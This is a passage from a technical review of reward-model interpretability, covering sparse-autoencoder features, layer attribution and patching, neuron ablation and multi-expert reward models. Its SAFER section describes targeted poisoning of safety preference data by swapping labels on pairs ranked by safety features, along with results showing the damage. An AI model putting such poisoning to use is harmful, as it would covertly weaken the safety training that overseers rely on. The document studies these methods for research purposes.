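|---|---|---|---|
| Starting models | Llama 3, 3 and 8 billion parameters | Llama 3.2, 1 and 3 billion | Gemma 2, 2 and 9 billion; Llama 3.1, 8 billion |
| Preference pairs for training | 80,000, general | About 102,000, safety | About 1,000 per domain |
| Features | 65,536 in the larger model, 192 active | 16,384, 64 active | 256 selected from a public dictionary |
| Source of the score | Linear head on the activations | The original reward head | Nonlinear head on 256 projections |
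| Closest approach to a causal test | Changing a feature's weight | Changing a feature's activation | Replacing the features with random directions |

None of these projects applies the formula above to an ordinary reward model's final hidden state. SAFER comes closest, but its autoencoder takes its input from a layer three quarters of the way up the model, where a feature's effect on the score is not simply its activation times its alignment.

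### SARM: a reward head that reads only features

Zhang and colleagues first trained an autoencoder on the hidden states halfway up a Llama model, using sentence endings from about a billion tokens of web text. They chose sentence endings because they wanted features of whole passages, not of single words. They then discarded the upper half of the model and the decoder, froze the encoder and attached a linear head to the activations:

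r = Σ v_i f_i

Finally, they trained the head and the lower half of the model on preference pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss. The head never receives the reconstruction error, so information that the features miss can't affect the score. The decomposition is therefore exact, but it describes a new reward model rather than an existing one.

Losing that information did not obviously reduce accuracy. The larger version scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, the highest in the paper's comparison, while an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model scored 71.8. The comparison did not include the strongest models on the leaderboard. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the trained encoder with a randomly initialised layer of the same size, the score fell to 68.4. The meaningful features therefore helped, though the model without them still beat ArmoRM, which scored 66.5.

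The benefit depended on the task. Nearly half of that 5.2-point gain came from Ties, the smallest section, and another quarter came from Focus. In mathematics, the random layer scored slightly higher (64.5 against 63.9), so the accuracy results give no evidence that the learned features captured mathematical correctness better than the random layer did.

### What a mathematics feature does to the score

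To label the features, Zhang and colleagues ran SARM on the test set RM-Bench, collected the passages that activated each feature and asked GPT-4o to describe what they had in common. GPT-4o described one feature's passages, which include the ends of worked solutions, as being about calculations and programming. That feature's weight in the reward head is +0.00080. Two features for harmful advice and offensive language have weights of about −0.0009 and −0.0008.

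A feature for mathematical content can have a positive weight even if the reward model doesn't reward good mathematics. If a right and a wrong solution activate the feature equally, it adds the same amount to both scores and cancels out, like the arbitrary offset in the Bradley–Terry loss. It affects the choice only if one solution activates it more, perhaps by ending with a neatly boxed answer. A feature can therefore identify a topic without being an objective. To distinguish the two, researchers would need to know how much more the feature activates on average in right solutions than in wrong ones, which the paper doesn't report.

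The labels are also imprecise. The sentence "This approach promotes code reusability and modularity" appears among the examples for both the calculation feature and a feature labelled general advice. The examples for a feature about ethical considerations include a stock closing line that invites further questions. A feature for offensive language was active on a mild joke about a bar and on advice to live frugally under false names. GPT-4o was asked to find a common theme, and it may have supplied one where the passages share something simpler, such as a friendly ending.

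Zhang and colleagues trained the lower layers after freezing the encoder, so the encoder now receives different hidden states from the ones it was trained to rewrite. The original reason to expect one concept per feature therefore no longer fully applies. GPT-4o labelled the features after this change, so the labels at least describe the finished model.

### Changing one feature's weight

SARM makes it easy to change a preference. Multiplying a feature's weight v_i by a constant c changes each response's score by (c − 1) v_i f_i, so the score stays the same wherever the feature is inactive. Changing one preference in an ordinary reward model is harder because dictionary vectors overlap. Adding a small multiple t of d_i to the reward direction changes the alignment of every other feature j by t (d_i · d_j), so a change aimed at one feature also affects similar ones.

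Zhang and colleagues selected the feature that best separated chosen from rejected responses in RM-Bench's safety pairs and multiplied its weight by a constant. On RewardBench 2, the scores of good responses to safety prompts rose clearly, while all other scores barely changed. The paper shows this result only in a pair of graphs.

The formula guarantees that the score changes only where the feature is active. The experiment shows that this feature is active mainly in good responses to safety prompts. However, the comparison group mixes bad responses to safety prompts with responses to every other kind of prompt. The bad responses are the ones that matter for ranking, and a rise in their scores could be hard to see among so many others. Comparing accuracy on safety before and after the change would be a clearer test.

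### SAFER: finding the safety features

Shi and colleagues began with reward models trained only on safety preferences. For each feature they added up its activation over all chosen responses (F⁺) and all rejected ones (F⁻), then calculated

s = (F⁺ − F⁻) / (F⁺ + F⁻ + C)

where the constant C, the average total across features, keeps rarely active features from getting extreme scores. GPT-4o then rated the features with the largest scores, positive or negative, from 1 to 5 for relevance to safety. The researchers kept those rated 5, which left 32.

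GPT-4o's ratings matched people's exactly on over 80% of 500 random features and never differed by more than 2 points. This is better support than the labels in SARM have, but it covers only whether a feature concerns safety. Unsafe content and refusals both get a 5 on the rating scale, so a high rating doesn't show which one the feature tracks.

GPT-4o described the top-ranked feature as content that promotes harmful or discriminatory material, but its score of +0.59 means it was more active in chosen responses. It may respond to refusals that mention the harmful request. Another feature, named "harmful or unsafe content", was more active in rejected responses, but a human and GPT-4o both described it as being about avoiding harm. In one example, the rejected response refuses to give tips for a move in a video game. The feature might therefore track needless caution, which is nearly the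 opposite of what its name suggests.

### Poisoning and cleaning the training data

Shi and colleagues used the 32 features to rank the training pairs by how much safer the chosen response looked than the rejected one. They then swapped the labels on the top-ranked pairs and trained new reward models. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench's safety and chat sections after swapping 5% of the labels.

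| How the researchers picked the pairs | 1 billion, safety | 1 billion, chat | 3 billion, safety | 3 billion, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No labels swapped | 92.3 | 89.4 | 94.9 | 89.1 |
| At random | 92.8 | 84.1 | 93.9 | 84.6 |
| By the gap in reward | 77.7 | 57.5 | 81.1 | 54.5 |
| By the safety features | 71.8 | 91.3 | 75.1 | 90.5 |

Ranking the pairs by the features lowered accuracy most on safety and not at all on chat. Ranking them by GPT-4o-mini's own scores worked much less well, lowering the smaller model's safety accuracy only to 91.9 and its chat accuracy to 76.8. The features therefore contain information about the pairs that GPT-4o-mini did not provide when asked directly.

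Cleaning the data had a much smaller effect. Removing the 4% of pairs that looked worst for safety raised safety accuracy from 92.3 to 94.2 in the smaller model and from 94.9 to 96.5 in the larger one. These gains are only about 14 and 12 items in the safety section. For the larger model with 8% of pairs removed, one of the paper's tables lists 95.95 and another lists 94.83. That is a difference of 1.12 points, compared with the larger model's gain of 1.6 points from removing 4%.

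Both experiments change the training data and then train a new reward model. They show that the features can be used to find pairs that teach safety, but not whether the original model's score depends on those features. Shi and colleagues tested this separately on a small scale. They took a feature that GPT-4o associated with refusing harmful requests and multiplied its activation by five while the reward model was scoring. The scores of chosen responses rose by an average of 1.04 in 20 safety pairs and 0.02 in 20 chat pairs.

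This is the most direct causal evidence in the three projects because the experiment changes the hidden state of an existing reward model and lets the remaining layers compute the score from it. However, it tests only one feature on 40 pairs and does not compare it with an unrelated feature that is equally active. A fivefold increase may also push the hidden state outside its normal range. The paper reports the effect on a rejected response in only one example, where that response's score did not change and the chosen response's score rose from 4.72 to 5.94.

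The paper also tests the method with dictionaries of other sizes. With half as many features, swapping 5% of the labels lowered the smaller model's safety accuracy to 65.0, and with twice as many, to 68.4. The targeted damage is therefore robust to the dictionary's size. The same 32 features might not reappear in another dictionary, though, since different sets could rank the pairs in much the same way. None of the three projects checks whether a second training run finds matching features.

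### SparseRM: features or just directions?

SparseRM selects features by how often they are active, ignoring how strongly. For each feature, it subtracts the share of bad responses that activate it from the share of good responses that do. If a feature is active in 30% of true answers and 10% of false ones, the difference is 20 points. SparseRM takes the 128 features with the largest differences in each direction and projects the hidden state onto their dictionary vectors (h · d_i). A small nonlinear reward head takes these projections as input. The language model stays frozen.

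Liu and colleagues trained separate heads on TruthfulQA, a question set for truthfulness, and on two kinds of safety data. The table gives accuracy on held-out pairs with the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model.

| What the reward head reads | PKU-SafeRLHF | Red-teaming | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature activations | 92.4 | 88.4 | 91.4 |
| Projections on random directions | 93.0 | 88.0 | 90.7 |
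| Projections on selected dictionary vectors | 94.4 | 90.2 | 93.6 |
| The whole hidden state | 94.7 | 90.3 | 93.6 |

Directions chosen with an autoencoder do only 1.4 to 2.9 points better than random ones, and skipping the autoencoder works at least as well. In the first row, using activations directly does about 2 points worse than using the whole hidden state. SARM may have avoided this loss because its lower layers could adapt to the encoder during training.

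The selected directions did have a small advantage when the reward model filtered responses for training a language model. The SparseRM version gave results 0.3 to 1.2 points better than the whole-state version on all three tests.

Using projections also weakens the interpretation. If the dictionary vectors have a length of one, then

h · d_i = f_i + Σ_(j≠i) f_j (d_j · d_i) + (m + e) · d_i

so the projection on one feature's vector includes parts of every active feature that overlaps with it, as well as part of the reconstruction error. It is usually not zero even when the feature is inactive. A label that describes when the feature is active may therefore not describe what the reward head reads.

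For truthfulness, Liu and colleagues looked up the ten highest-ranked features on Neuronpedia, a public website of feature descriptions. They consider four relevant: concluding statements, negation or disagreement, joking or fooling, and untrue remarks. The feature for untrue remarks fits truthfulness well. The negation feature could rank highly because TruthfulQA asks about common misconceptions, so its true answers may often deny something. Testing the head on true answers that affirm and false answers that deny would show whether it responds to truthfulness or to denial.

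### Unstable features

A feature can predict preferences well on ordinary data and still be a poor basis for a score. In *Preference Instability in Reward Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) use sparse autoencoders to study reward models whose preferences change when the meaning of the input stays the same. They hypothesize that such models rely too much on features that are predictive but brittle. They test paraphrases, inserted patterns and hidden triggers. SAFER and SparseRM both select features by how well they separate good responses from bad ones, so neither would screen out brittle features.

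### Applying the method to the preference data

In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) apply the technique to preference datasets without using a reward model's hidden states. They convert both responses in a pair into text embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) and train an autoencoder on the difference between the two embeddings. Each dataset gets its own dictionary of 32 features, with four active per pair on average.

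Movva and colleagues check their labels more strictly than the other projects do. GPT-5 writes a description of each feature from five response pairs, and a smaller model uses only that description to judge which response in each of 300 new pairs has more of the feature. The researchers keep the feature only if these judgements correlate significantly with its activations. They then use logistic regression to estimate how much each feature changes a response's chance of winning, holding the difference in length constant.

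| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's assistant data) | Complies with violent or illegal requests | −14 |
| LMArena (votes by website visitors) | Refuses the request | −31 |
| PRISM | Neutral, formal tone | +9 |
| Reddit | Informal language or slang | +7 |
| PRISM | States definite opinions instead of staying neutral | −8 |
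| Reddit | Gives a definite, unqualified answer | +8 |

Preferences differ between datasets, and a reward model trained on a mixture of them would receive conflicting preference labels about refusals and tone. But the datasets differ in their raters, prompts and responses as well as their tasks, so the table doesn't show which of these causes the difference. Because each dataset has its own dictionary, comparisons also depend on the wording of the feature labels. A single autoencoder trained on all the datasets would allow a direct comparison of the same features.

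A reward model can't learn from labels to value a quality if no pair of responses in the dataset differs in it, so the way developers generate responses matters too. Annotators for PRISM and Community Alignment were given the same instructions to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses came from 21 language models and differ mostly in style, tone and willingness to answer. Community Alignment's came from one model that the researchers had asked for diverse values, and they differ mostly in content.

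Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and code, partly because text embeddings are unlikely to represent correctness. Their results therefore can't show whether raters value different things in programs than in summaries.

The clearest figures on whether a few features are enough come from predicting people's choices from the features alone. These predictions reached an average AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a fine-tuned reward model. AUC is the chance of ranking a random positive example above a random negative one, and guessing gives 0.5. By the paper's calculation, the features achieved 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing. An earlier version, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, similarly found that 5 to 10 concepts account for much of the predictable preference. These results concern people's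 choices rather than a reward model's scores. A reward model could match those choices equally well while spreading its score over hundreds of features, and the SARM paper doesn't report how much of a score comes from the few largest features.

The features also match some of the reasons people give. In Community Alignment, where some annotators explained their choices, at least one active feature matched the explanation in 60.4% of pairs, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features. Movva and colleagues note that the features correlate with people's choices but may not cause them. Their test on LMArena shows that the labels do affect a reward model, whatever the raters' reasons were. Using the refusal feature to find and relabel harmful examples improved safety on RewardBench 2 by 37% with no loss in overall performance.

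## Layers and neurons that serve different objectives

Probes, principal components and sparse autoencoders analyze a hidden state after the network has computed it, so they don't show which parts of the network produced it. A reward model might check programs for bugs in some layers and judge the tone of chat responses in others, or it might use the same layers for everything. Attribution and activation patching can help show which of these is the case.

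### Splitting the score by layer

Each layer of a transformer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the information at each token. Each part computes a vector and adds it to a running total, so the final hidden state at the last token is a sum:

h = e + Σ (a_l + m_l)

Here e is the starting vector for the last token, and a_l and m_l are the vectors that attention and the MLP add in layer l. Substituting this into r = w · h + b gives

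r = w · e + Σ (w · a_l + w · m_l) + b

An 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 32 layers, so the sum has 64 contributions from attention and MLPs. Subtracting the scores of two responses to the same prompt cancels b, and also cancels the starting vector if both responses end with the same token. The 64 components then account for the whole difference in score.

However, Llama models rescale the sum h before it reaches the reward head, dividing it by its root-mean-square size s and multiplying each entry by a learned constant. If w' is the reward direction with those constants included, a component that adds the vector c contributes w' · c / s. These contributions still add up exactly, but s depends on all the components and differs between the two responses. Nadaf, whose reward-lens library computes the split, leaves out the rescaling and calls the result a small inconsistency. Nadaf also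 says that the contributions should match the model's own score to within rounding error, which would require including the rescaling.

### Contribution and dependence

Attribution measures only what a component adds directly along the reward direction. A component can also affect the reward indirectly, through later layers that use its output. Activation patching, which here replaces an activation from the chosen response with one from the rejected response, can detect this indirect effect because the later layers recompute after the swap.

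Suppose the chosen response is a correct program, the rejected one has a bug, and three components make the correct program score 1.5 points higher.

| Invented component | What it does | Attribution | Change in score when patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early attention | Signals that the program is correct, in a direction orthogonal to w | 0 | −1.5 |
| Late MLP | Adds 1.5 if it receives that signal | +1.5 | 0 |
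| Last MLP | Adds 1.5 if it receives the signal and the late MLP has added nothing | 0 | 0 |

Attribution assigns the whole gap to the late MLP, but patching that MLP has no effect because the last MLP compensates. Patching the early attention removes the whole gap. Patching one component at a time makes both MLPs look irrelevant, and only patching them together would show that the score depends on at least one of them being intact.

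### Two reward models on four kinds of pair

Nadaf studied two reward models, ArmoRM and a Skywork model with a single head. For each model, Nadaf used 200 RewardBench pairs each for helpfulness, safety and correctness, and 95 for verbosity. For each kind of pair, Nadaf listed the ten components with the largest contributions, then compared lists by dividing the number of components two lists share by the number of distinct components across both.

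The overlap between any two lists was 0.82 to 1.00 in Skywork, meaning they shared nine or ten components, and 0.43 to 0.67 in ArmoRM, meaning they shared six to eight. Nadaf concludes that Skywork uses the same components for every objective and that ArmoRM uses different ones for different objectives.

The result for Skywork is weak evidence against specialisation because whole layers are such large units. Its last MLP was among the ten largest contributors in at least 198 of 200 pairs for each of the three main kinds. That MLP contains 14,336 neurons, so correctness and safety could depend on entirely different neurons within it. The last layers may also contribute heavily to any score simply because they add large vectors.

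For ArmoRM, Nadaf replaced the 19 heads with their plain average, leaving out the gating network and the verbosity correction. The average is the same for every prompt, so the gate's changing weights can't explain why the lists differ. The 19 objectives couldn't have shaped the layers either, because ArmoRM's developers froze the backbone after ordinary Bradley–Terry training. The lists could differ because the two backbones differ, because the averaged direction gives the components unusual weights, or because ArmoRM's rankings are noisier. For helpfulness, ArmoRM's second most frequent component ranked in the top ten in only 139 of 200 pairs, compared with 196 in Skywork. Comparing lists from two random halves of the helpfulness pairs would show how much lists differ without any specialisation.

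Nadaf also measured how early the preference forms by projecting the hidden state after each layer onto the reward direction and finding the first layer where the gap between the two responses reaches half its final size.

| Kind of pair | Skywork, depth at half the gap | Skywork, average final gap | ArmoRM, depth at half the gap | ArmoRM, average final gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 91% | 4.5 | 64% | 0.02 |
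| Verbosity | 93% | 5.2 | 68% | 0.05 |
| Helpfulness | 90% | 6.4 | 73% | 0.08 |
| Safety | 90% | 9.4 | 78% | 0.10 |

ArmoRM's depths are earlier and more variable, which the paper attributes to its multi-objective design. They also increase with the size of the final gap, which suggests a simpler explanation. When the final gap is close to zero, even a small fluctuation in an early layer can exceed half of that gap. Skywork's depths barely differ between the four kinds of pair.

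### Why patching disagreed with attribution

The attribution results cover all the pairs, but the comparison with patching used only one pair each for helpfulness, correctness and safety. Patching all 64 components takes about 30 minutes per pair, so covering 695 pairs would take two weeks for each model.

| Pair | Skywork, rank correlation | ArmoRM, rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
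| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |
| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

Nadaf's explanation is that late MLPs are redundant because other components make up for the loss of one, as in the invented example, while nothing can replace what the early layers supply. But this can't apply to the last MLP, because only the rescaling and the reward head come after it. Replacing its output at the last token should therefore change the score by roughly its attribution. On Skywork's helpfulness pair, the last MLP had the largest attribution, 5.60, yet Nadaf reports that patching the late MLPs with high attribution had almost no effect.

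The way the library aligns the two responses could explain this. It copies activations position by position, up to the length of the shorter sequence. If the chosen response is longer, its last token keeps its original activation, and patching the last MLP can't change the score. Copying by position may also exaggerate the importance of early layers, because the fortieth token of one response receives the activation of an unrelated fortieth token in the other. Patching Skywork's first MLP changed the score by 30.3, nearly five times the average helpfulness gap of 6.4, which suggests that the patch produced a hidden state unlike either response's.

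Attribution and patching can disagree, but these six comparisons are poor evidence of how often they do in reward models. A better test would use pairs that align token by token, such as a correct program and a copy with one operator changed.

The patching results also suggest specialisation that attribution would miss. In Skywork, the largest effects on the helpfulness pair came from the first two layers, while those on the correctness pair came from attention about a third of the way up the model. But there was only one pair of each kind, so the difference may reflect the particular responses and their lengths.

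### Training on helpfulness, harmlessness or both

Nobody knows exactly which training pairs taught a finished reward model which objective. To control this, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained their own reward models in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*. They used Anthropic's assistant data, which has separate sets of preference pairs for helpfulness and harmlessness, and trained one model on each set and one on both. They repeated this with three random seeds for each of six small language models, three sizes of GPT-2 and three of SmolLM2, which gave 54 reward models.

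The mixed models were less accurate than the single-objective models on held-out pairs of the kind they had been trained on. The last column compares each mixed model with the midpoint of the two single-objective models.

| Starting model | Helpful | Harmless | Mixed | Mixed model's shortfall, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 69.2% | 70.3% | 64.9% | 4.8 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 71.3% | 72.0% | 68.2% | 3.5 |
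| GPT-2 Large | 69.1% | 72.1% | 64.7% | 5.9 |
| SmolLM2, 135 million | 70.3% | 70.6% | 64.4% | 6.1 |
| SmolLM2, 360 million | 72.8% | 72.3% | 68.5% | 4.0 |
| SmolLM2, 1.7 billion | 74.5% | 73.8% | 73.2% | 1.0 |

This is good evidence of interference in small models. But in SmolLM2, the shortfall shrinks from about six points to one as the model grows, so an 8-billion-parameter reward model might show almost none. GPT-2 doesn't follow this trend, but the accuracy of its largest mixed model varied a lot between seeds.

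Tanwar and Atanasova also took the benchmark items that at least one specialist gets right and measured the share that the mixed model gets right too. This share, or retention, averaged 0.567 on 17 helpfulness tasks and 0.623 on 8 harmlessness tasks, which they describe as limited transfer. But if the mixed model's correct answers were unrelated to the specialists', its retention on each task would equal its accuracy. The mixed models' accuracy averaged about 0.50 on the helpfulness tasks and 0.61 on the harmlessness tasks. Low retention therefore mostly reflects low accuracy and doesn't by itself show that mixed training erased what the specialists had learned.

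Retention also counts an item as learned if either specialist gets it right, even when neither can judge that kind of item. XSTest, part of RewardBench, contains dangerous requests and harmless ones that sound dangerous.

| Reward model | Correct when it should prefer a refusal | Correct when it should prefer an answer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 98.7% | 5.8% | 52.2% |
| Helpful | 11.5% | 91.4% | 51.4% |
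| Mixed | 86.1% | 63.9% | 75.0% |

The harmless models prefer refusals almost regardless of the request, and the helpful models prefer answers. On nearly every item, at least one of the two types is right, but only the mixed models, which were trained on both objectives, can distinguish requests that should be refused from those that should be answered to a useful degree.

Some of the harmless models' other successes may have a similarly simple cause, a tendency to penalise responses that look helpful. The harmless models outperformed the helpful models on pairs where an appealing response fails to follow the instruction, and Tanwar and Atanasova infer that harmlessness training makes a reward model harder to deceive. But the harmless models also scored the worse response higher in 82% of the easiest AlpacaEval pairs, which compare a strong language model's output with a weak one's. A model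 that penalises responses that look helpful would do well whenever the worse response looks more helpful.

### Are the chosen neurons specific to an objective?

Each MLP neuron adds a fixed vector to the hidden state, scaled by an activation that depends on the input. A neuron's direct contribution to the score is therefore its activation multiplied by its vector's alignment with w, as with a sparse autoencoder's features. Tanwar and Atanasova selected neurons by activation alone, taking the 10% with the highest average activation on the data for each specialist's objective.

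A neuron that is highly active on all text would pass this test for every objective. To check whether a neuron is specific to one objective, one could apply the same selection to the language model before preference training, or compare the neuron's activation on helpfulness data with its activation on harmlessness data. Tanwar and Atanasova tried selecting the neurons whose activation had changed most from the starting model. Switching those off did less damage than switching off the most active ones, which shows that the most active neurons matter more but not that they serve one objective.

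Setting the selected neurons to zero lowered the harmless models' accuracy by about 12 points on harmlessness tasks and the helpful models' accuracy by about 7 points on helpfulness tasks. It also raised their accuracy on the other objective's tasks, by 1 point for the harmless models and 5 for the helpful ones. Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that the neurons support their own objective and suppress the other.

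General damage to the reward model would produce the same pattern. The specialists did far worse than chance on many of the opposing tasks, so anything that made their choices more random would raise their scores on those tasks.

| Task | Harmless models, before | Harmless models, after | Helpful models, before | Helpful models, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest, should refuse | 98.7% | 71.2% | 11.5% | 27.5% |
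| XSTest, should answer | 5.8% | 32.8% | 91.4% | 70.1% |
| AlpacaEval, easy pairs | 17.8% | 35.4% | 87.4% | 69.0% |
| Adversarial instructions with similar wording | 74.3% | 62.3% | 23.5% | 31.1% |

Ablation moved average accuracy closer to 50%, the rate expected from guessing, on 16 of the study's 17 RewardBench subsets for the harmless models and on all 17 for the helpful models. It also moved the scores closer to zero. These results show that the neurons strongly affect the score, but not that they oppose the other objective.

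Zero is also an unnatural value for a neuron that is normally very active. Replacing each activation with its average would remove the information it carries while keeping its usual level. When Tanwar and Atanasova tried this on the harmless models, accuracy on held-out preference pairs was between 5 points below and 7 points above the original for five of the six starting models, but fell to 22% for the sixth. For several of the helpful models, using the average did more damage than using zero. Because the results varied widely between seeds, they used zero in the main experiments.

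### Neurons that both objectives share

The helpful and harmless models shared about half of their selected neurons, measured as a fraction of all neurons on either list. Random selections with the same number of neurons in each layer overlapped by 30%. This control accounts for the concentration of selected neurons in the late layers, but not for neurons that are active on every input. All three reward models also start from the same language model, so they could have inherited many of the shared neurons without learning anything in common from preferences.

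Tanwar and Atanasova then set each group of neurons to zero in the mixed models. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Neurons set to zero | Harmlessness tasks | Helpfulness tasks | XSTest, should refuse | XSTest, should answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | −10.0 | −4.4 | −25.5 | −5.8 |
| Harmless list only | −1.2 | −0.8 | −5.0 | +6.2 |
| Helpful list only | 0.0 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −1.6 |

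The shared group does the most damage, partly because it is bigger. With an overlap of one half, it has about twice as many neurons as either other group, and its neurons are probably more active too. A fairer comparison would match the groups for size and activation.

Removing the neurons found only on the harmless list makes the mixed models prefer refusals less often. This lowers accuracy on dangerous requests and raises it on harmless ones, so the effects cancel in the averages and the neurons look unimportant. Accuracy on the harmless requests rises from 62.3% to 68.5%, which general damage can't explain because it would push accuracy toward 50%. This is the study's best evidence for neurons that serve one objective, although the effect is small. Removing the neurons found only on the helpful list has no comparable effect.

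Tanwar and Atanasova tested what the shared neurons contribute by replacing the neurons' activations in the mixed model with those from the helpful model, and separately with those from the harmless model. They scored each task +1 if both replacements moved accuracy in the same direction, −1 if they moved it in opposite directions, and 0 if neither changed it.

| Neurons patched | Harmlessness tasks | Helpfulness tasks |
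|---|---|---|
| Shared | −0.500 | −0.039 |
| Random control for the shared group | +0.375 | +0.088 |
| On one list only | +0.375 | −0.029 |
| Random control for those on one list only | 0.000 | +0.019 |

On harmlessness tasks, a score of −0.5 means that the effects were opposite about three quarters of the time, if every replacement had some effect. The random control makes this fairly good evidence that the shared neurons contain different information in the two specialists. Some opposition is expected, because the mixed models' preference for refusals lies between those of the two specialists, so moving towards one means moving away from the other. On helpfulness tasks, the scores are all close to zero, so the evidence that the two objectives compete for the same neurons comes from refusals and similar choices.

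It is unclear whether these findings apply to larger reward models. Even within the study, setting the selected neurons to zero had almost no effect on GPT-2 Large's harmless models but lowered the scores of SmolLM2-1.7B's harmless models by about 24 points on harmlessness tasks. A larger model has more neurons, so it could keep the objectives further apart, as the shrinking shortfall in SmolLM2 would suggest, or its objectives could share general-purpose neurons just as heavily. Training specialist and mixed versions of an 8-billion-parameter model would help settle this.

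The two objectives also used different prompts. The harmlessness data are mostly conversations in which people tried to get harmful responses, so neurons active on this data may respond to the topic of the conversation rather than the quality of the response.

### A proposal that assumes specialised circuits

*Circuit-Aware Reward Training* (Liu, 2025) proposes that reward models develop distinct circuits (groups of components that work together) for rare kinds of preference. Because these circuits get little training, their scores would be unreliable, and reinforcement learning could exploit them. To address this, Liu suggests finding the circuits, measuring how vulnerable they are, and generating training data that activates them.

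This position paper reports no experiments. It defines a circuit as specialised if its average activation is higher on rare inputs than on common ones by more than some threshold. This is stricter than choosing the most active neurons, because a neuron that is equally active on everything would not qualify. But it would still pick out neurons that respond to a rare topic without affecting the score, so Liu adds activation patching as a check. The paper also states, without proof, a limit on how much worse a reward model can do on rare inputs. This limit depends on the number of specialised circuits.

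Neither Nadaf nor Tanwar and Atanasova compared rare inputs with common ones, so their results don't test the hypothesis directly. But the neurons with the largest effects in the mixed models were on both lists, which suggests that a method that assumes cleanly separate circuits might miss much of what determines a score.

### Building a separate expert for each task

Developers can also impose specialisation by giving each task its own reward model. In *DMoERM*, Quan (2024) first tested whether training on several tasks together does any harm. The reward models started from a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the data were almost entirely in Chinese.

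| Training data | Accuracy on roleplay | Accuracy on chitchat | Accuracy on text creation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same task only | 56.7% | 54.3% | 58.1% |
| The better of the two other tasks | 52.4% | 51.1% | 50.3% |
| All three tasks | 52.0% | 51.5% | 54.8% |

Adding data from other tasks lowered accuracy by 3 to 5 points. Models trained on a different task scored close to chance, so they transferred little of what they had learned. But even the best accuracy was only 58%, and models that had learned the preferences well might interfere with one another less or have more in common.

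In Quan's full design, a small classifier sends each prompt to one of five reward models, which cover text creation, roleplay, factual questions, questions of opinion, and chitchat. Each reward model contains five or six experts, and each expert learns one quality, such as empathy or conversational sense in the roleplay model. The experts share a backbone, and each adds a small set of trainable weights to it. To label the training data, Quan asked the language model ERNIE Bot to compare each pair of responses on one quality, repeated the question with the responses in the opposite order, and kept only the consistent verdicts.

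The roleplay experts matched these labels on 80% to 86% of test pairs. Combining them raised accuracy on people's overall preferences from 56% to 68%. The experts were also trained on ERNIE Bot's judgements, and the final stage used preference data that the 56% model was not trained on, so specialisation alone doesn't explain the gain. A version that didn't separate the tasks came second in the comparison, so much of the benefit came from the named qualities. According to Quan, the labels cost about $3,000, and training for each task takes about eight times as long as training an ordinary reward model.

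The named qualities don't give an exact decomposition either. The network that combines the experts takes their hidden states as input rather than their scores, so it can use information that no expert's score includes. A developer can see from an empathy score of 0.8 what that expert would predict, but not how much empathy added to the reward.

More recent designs choose among experts or rewards in other ways. In Feng and colleagues' system, a language model selects or writes a reward function for each query, drawing on a library of tools that grows during use. *PrefMoE*, a 2026 reward model, uses expert heads and a soft gate to handle annotators who apply different criteria, but it scores sequences of states and actions rather than text.

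*Beyond Routing Weights* (2026) interprets such models by describing each expert by what it contributes to the reward, instead of by how much weight the router gives it. On Reddit data, descriptions based on the router mostly name a type of question, such as one about the lore of a fictional series. Descriptions based on contributions also cover the response, such as a preference for confident first-person explanations over terse, impersonal replies. ArmoRM's weights differ from its weighted score differences in the same way. Training pushes the experts to make different contributions, so their differences are not evidence that an ordinary reward model has the same division between its parts.

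### Merging a reward model with a domain model

Lin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *DogeRM*, add knowledge of a domain without any new preference training. They take a general reward model and a language model trained on mathematics or code, both built from the same starting model, and average their weights:

θ_merged = λ θ_domain + (1 − λ) θ_reward

In the main experiments, λ is 0.35. The merged model keeps the general model's reward head, so its reward direction w does not change. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench's code and mathematics pairs, and the percentage of GSM8K problems solved when the reward model picks the best of 16 solutions.

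| Reward model | Code pairs | Mathematics pairs | GSM8K, best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 78.9 | 68.2 | 35.3 |
| Merged with MetaMath | 85.7 | 79.6 | 40.7 |
| Merged with MAmmoTH (mathematics) | 84.1 | 85.2 | 40.5 |
| Merged with a code model | 84.3 | 71.8 | not tested |
| Merged with MAmmoTH and the code model | 83.0 | 85.2 | 39.5 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 93.5 | 55.0 | 44.2 |
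| Merged with MAmmoTH2-Plus (mathematics) | 92.6 | 85.0 | 46.6 |

Since w stays the same, the improvement must come from changes in the hidden states. The general reward model may have already given enough weight to correctness but had a backbone that detected errors poorly, one of the two possibilities in the example of the buggy, commented program. In that case, better performance on a task doesn't require a separate objective for it.

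The gains are only partly specific to each domain. The mathematics models helped most with mathematics, but merging with MetaMath raised accuracy on RewardBench's code pairs by 6.8 points, more than the 5.4 from merging with the code model. On the code pairs of another benchmark, Auto-J Eval, the code model helped more, raising accuracy from 76.2% to 82.1%, while either mathematics model raised it to 79.8%. Merging with the Llama 2 model lowered accuracy on Chat Hard by 2 to 3 points and on safety by about 1 point.

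The large gains on mathematics pairs may also exaggerate the improvement in judging correctness. For the Mistral model, accuracy on these pairs rose by 30 points, but performance at choosing the best of 16 solutions improved by only 2.4 points. RewardBench's mathematics pairs compare human solutions with incorrect ones written by a language model, so a reward model that favoured the language model's style would do badly on them. Merging could raise accuracy by weakening that preference, but this would help much less in choosing among 16 solutions all from the same language model.
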